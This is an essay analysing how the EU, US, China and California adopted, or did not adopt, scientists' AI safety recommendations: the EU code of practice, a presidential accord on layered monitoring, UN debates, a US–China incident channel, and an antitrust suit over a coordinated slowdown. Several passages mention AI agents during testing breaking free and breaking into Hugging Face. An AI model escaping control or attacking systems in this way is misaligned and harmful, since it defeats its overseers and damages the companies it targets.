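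The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments from more than 1,000 participants, including the companies that would have to follow the code. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

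The code is voluntary, but it has more influence over what companies do than most journal articles have. A company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign has to find another way to satisfy the Commission.

The Act also gives scientists a continuing role. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Commission's AI Office and can alert it to a model that seems to pose a serious risk. Unlike an open letter, its alerts have a legal basis and a specific recipient.

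### What the US government answered

In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House subcommittee, "We continue to push back against global AI governance" (Lima-Strong, 2026, in *Transcript*).

By September, Trump had signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with the statement's main term, "super intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Official American documents now use the term for AI in general, so an official who promises to promote "super intelligence" isn't necessarily promising to build what the signatories wanted to ban.

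*Pacing the Frontier* should have been easier for the administration to accept, since its signatories asked only for help in developing tools. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that about a week after the release of *Pacing the Frontier*, the White House was working with companies on undisclosed safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its approach as ad hoc.

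Trump rejected calls to slow AI development. After Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, Trump described the existential threat from AI as a "hoax" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Two weeks later he told reporters that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Trump's fullest response was the accord of 29 September, which he signed with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and give the reports to an independent committee of the board.

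Parts of the accord resemble what scientists had requested. Bengio and colleagues wanted oversight to begin before deployment, and the accord does cover training. They also wanted outside auditors, but with deep access to the models from the start of development. The accord doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply, and it has no penalties, as NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports. An auditor who depends on the company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

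Trump called the accord "morally binding" and proposed a committee of about ten people to oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They noted that the companies were already taking some of its measures or had previously promised to. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. But according to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the measures into law later. A future Congress could start from commitments that the companies' leaders have signed.

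### Answers at the UN and in Brussels

The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. A week before the accord, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. The US would instead monitor the technology through its Justice Department, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

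Before Trump's UN speech, the leaders of more than 20 countries had called for binding safety measures, but neither the US nor China joined them, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made a smaller request, asking the leading countries to share information about new safety risks. Bengio, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were scheduled for the next day's Security Council session, which France had organised. Scientists therefore still had an official audience at the UN, even though the US, home to the most advanced AI companies, had already rejected global rules.

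The White House announced that week that the US and China had agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom. Trump said he would rather not share much because the US was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

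On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue agents because it covers a model's whole life cycle (*La responsable européenne des technologies estime que l'Union est « bien armée »*, Foo). The Commission had asked more than 30 companies for information and was evaluating their replies. Four days after Virkkunen's comments, hundreds of scientists asked for a new international body to set containment standards.

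Four members of the European Parliament disagreed with her, including Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They argued that the law doesn't apply during research and testing, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A Commission spokesman replied that the law does apply from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

The Act's wording seems to support the lawmakers. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. But the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that this includes an agent attacking a real company. A court may eventually have to decide. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio and colleagues, had already listed the exclusion of systems still in development among the weaknesses of governments'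 plans.

Even if Virkkunen is right about the law, the EU may struggle to enforce it. The AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work, and Benifei thinks it needs many more technical experts. The 2024 article likewise recommended far more funding and talent than almost any government planned to provide.

### The antitrust suit

Companies that agree to a request to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law, because they are competitors agreeing to produce less or to improve their products more slowly. A request for a safety test doesn't raise this problem.

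On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies made their subscriptions less valuable by illegally agreeing to slow development, and they want to represent other subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September, when the leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly supported Amodei's essay within hours.

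The plaintiffs also trace the coordination back to the July statement, quoting its line about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The signatories saw this pressure as the reason to ask for government help, while the plaintiffs see it as evidence that rivals wanted to escape competition.

The July statement is probably not illegal in itself. American courts generally protect competitors who jointly petition the government, even for rules that would benefit them, and *Pacing the Frontier* is addressed to the US government. The September exchange was riskier because the company leaders were answering one another. But public agreement with an essay is much weaker evidence of a deal than a private meeting, and each leader could say he had reached the same view independently.

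The plaintiffs object to an agreement between companies to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself. OpenAI did something like this on its own on 28 September, when it halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer argued that AI could kill everyone if private companies controlled safety through self-serving agreements. Supporters of binding regulation could use the same argument.

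Amodei had anticipated the problem and wanted the government to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one to begin work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Both can be right, because a company can improve its own safety measures without a waiver but may need one to agree on a pace with its rivals.

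The accord could make such conversations easier, since the companies promised in it to meet regularly and set safety standards, and the president signed it too. But a presidential signature doesn't exempt anyone from antitrust law, so until a court rules, company lawyers have a good reason to discourage executives from signing the next open letter.

### A strong case and a weak one

The four tests from the California case are whether the recommendation came first, whether the texts match, whether officials credit the experts, and whether something else explains the result better. The answers differ greatly between two of the developments above.

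The safety chapter of the EU's code looks like a strong case of governments adopting scientists' recommendations. In their May 2024 article, published six months before the code's first draft, Bengio and colleagues argued that developers should have to demonstrate that risks are acceptable, and that decisions need large safety margins. The code requires developers to justify in writing why a model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins they allowed. The Commission credits independent experts with writing the code, and one of them was Bengio, the article's first author.

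Other factors also shaped the code. The Act already required companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, so any drafters would have had to address how to do so. The chairs could borrow from several companies' safety frameworks, and companies commented on every draft. The code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The article's recommendations included no such exceptions.

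Scientists probably had a strong influence on how European companies must show that a model is safe enough, but not on whether they must do so. The EU's negotiators settled the Act's main terms in December 2023 and the Parliament approved it in March 2024, both before the *Science* version came out. All three "adopted" entries in the table come from the Act, so the recommendations that the EU adopted most fully are among those least likely to have been adopted because of the article.

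The US–China incident channel looks like a weaker case of adoption. Bengio's written advice came in 2023, three years before the agreement, and the first step he recommended was talking to China. But the texts barely match. He wanted the two countries to agree on standards for managing and monitoring AI, and to promise not to use powerful AI in military attacks or to destabilise each other's government. The 2026 agreement covers conversations and a way to report unspecified incidents.

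It also fails the other two tests. Trump didn't credit scientists and had compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about global warming. Better explanations include that summer's break-ins and the months of trade bargaining around the summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in preparatory meetings with Chinese officials. Scientists may have helped make the subject respectable, but officials alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face would have had reason to want such a channel anyway.

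### Information and limits

Of the article's requests, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, registration and outside auditors would mainly give governments information. Safety cases, licensing and if-then commitments would mainly let governments limit what companies do, because a company that can't meet the standard would have to hold back a model. The budget request fits neither description.

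There are good reasons to expect governments to adopt disclosure and reporting requirements more readily than restrictions. Filing a report usually costs a company much less than delaying a product. Legislators who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that they want to know more, and officials need data to set sensible limits. SB 53 fits this expectation, since California kept disclosure and reporting but dropped the earlier bill's ban and shutdown requirement.

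The podcast host Wiblin thinks that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting might attract supermajorities in the next US Congress, but he doubts that rules strong enough to slow the AI race would. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He forecasts 56 Senate seats and 250 House seats for the Democrats, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin wants a slowdown, which makes his doubt that Congress would impose one more credible. He also lists "kill switches" among the measures that might pass, and these are closer to a limit on AI than whistleblower protection or incident reporting.

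The table of eight items supports the pattern less than these examples do. Counting its entries, with "adopted" and "partial" together as binding, gives:

| | Binding, at least in part | Voluntary | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, all four governments | 8 of 16 | 2 | 6 |
| Limits, all four governments | 4 of 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Information, without the EU | 4 of 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Limits, without the EU | 3 of 9 | 3 | 3 |

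Half of the entries on information requests are binding at least in part, compared with a third of the entries on limits. If the EU is excluded, the share is a third for both. Judging a few entries differently would change these numbers, and several Chinese entries come from the same article of one regulation. But the apparent success of information requests clearly depends a lot on a single European law.

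The US column fits the pattern worst. Its only entry with legal force is a limit, the export controls that held back particular models. The federal government can stop a company from releasing a model, but it has no law requiring companies to report incidents. China also had strong controls on launching chatbots before many of these recommendations existed. Neither government needed scientists to persuade it, because both used existing powers to protect national security or control public speech.

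Information requests may therefore have an advantage mainly where a proposal has to pass a legislature. In the EU and California, companies could lobby for weaker rules, and disclosure was easier to accept than a ban. An executive that can act alone doesn't need that compromise, so it can impose a limit quickly if it sees a threat and lift it just as quickly. Two legislatures are too few to establish this, but the new Congress will be another test.

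No government has adopted the recommendation to spend a third of research budgets on safety. It would cost companies more than a reporting rule, and a regulator would first have to decide what counts as safety research. A company could meet the target by relabelling work it was already doing. Bengio and colleagues also addressed the target to public funders, so governments could have applied it to their own research funding without passing a law for companies, but none of the four has done so.
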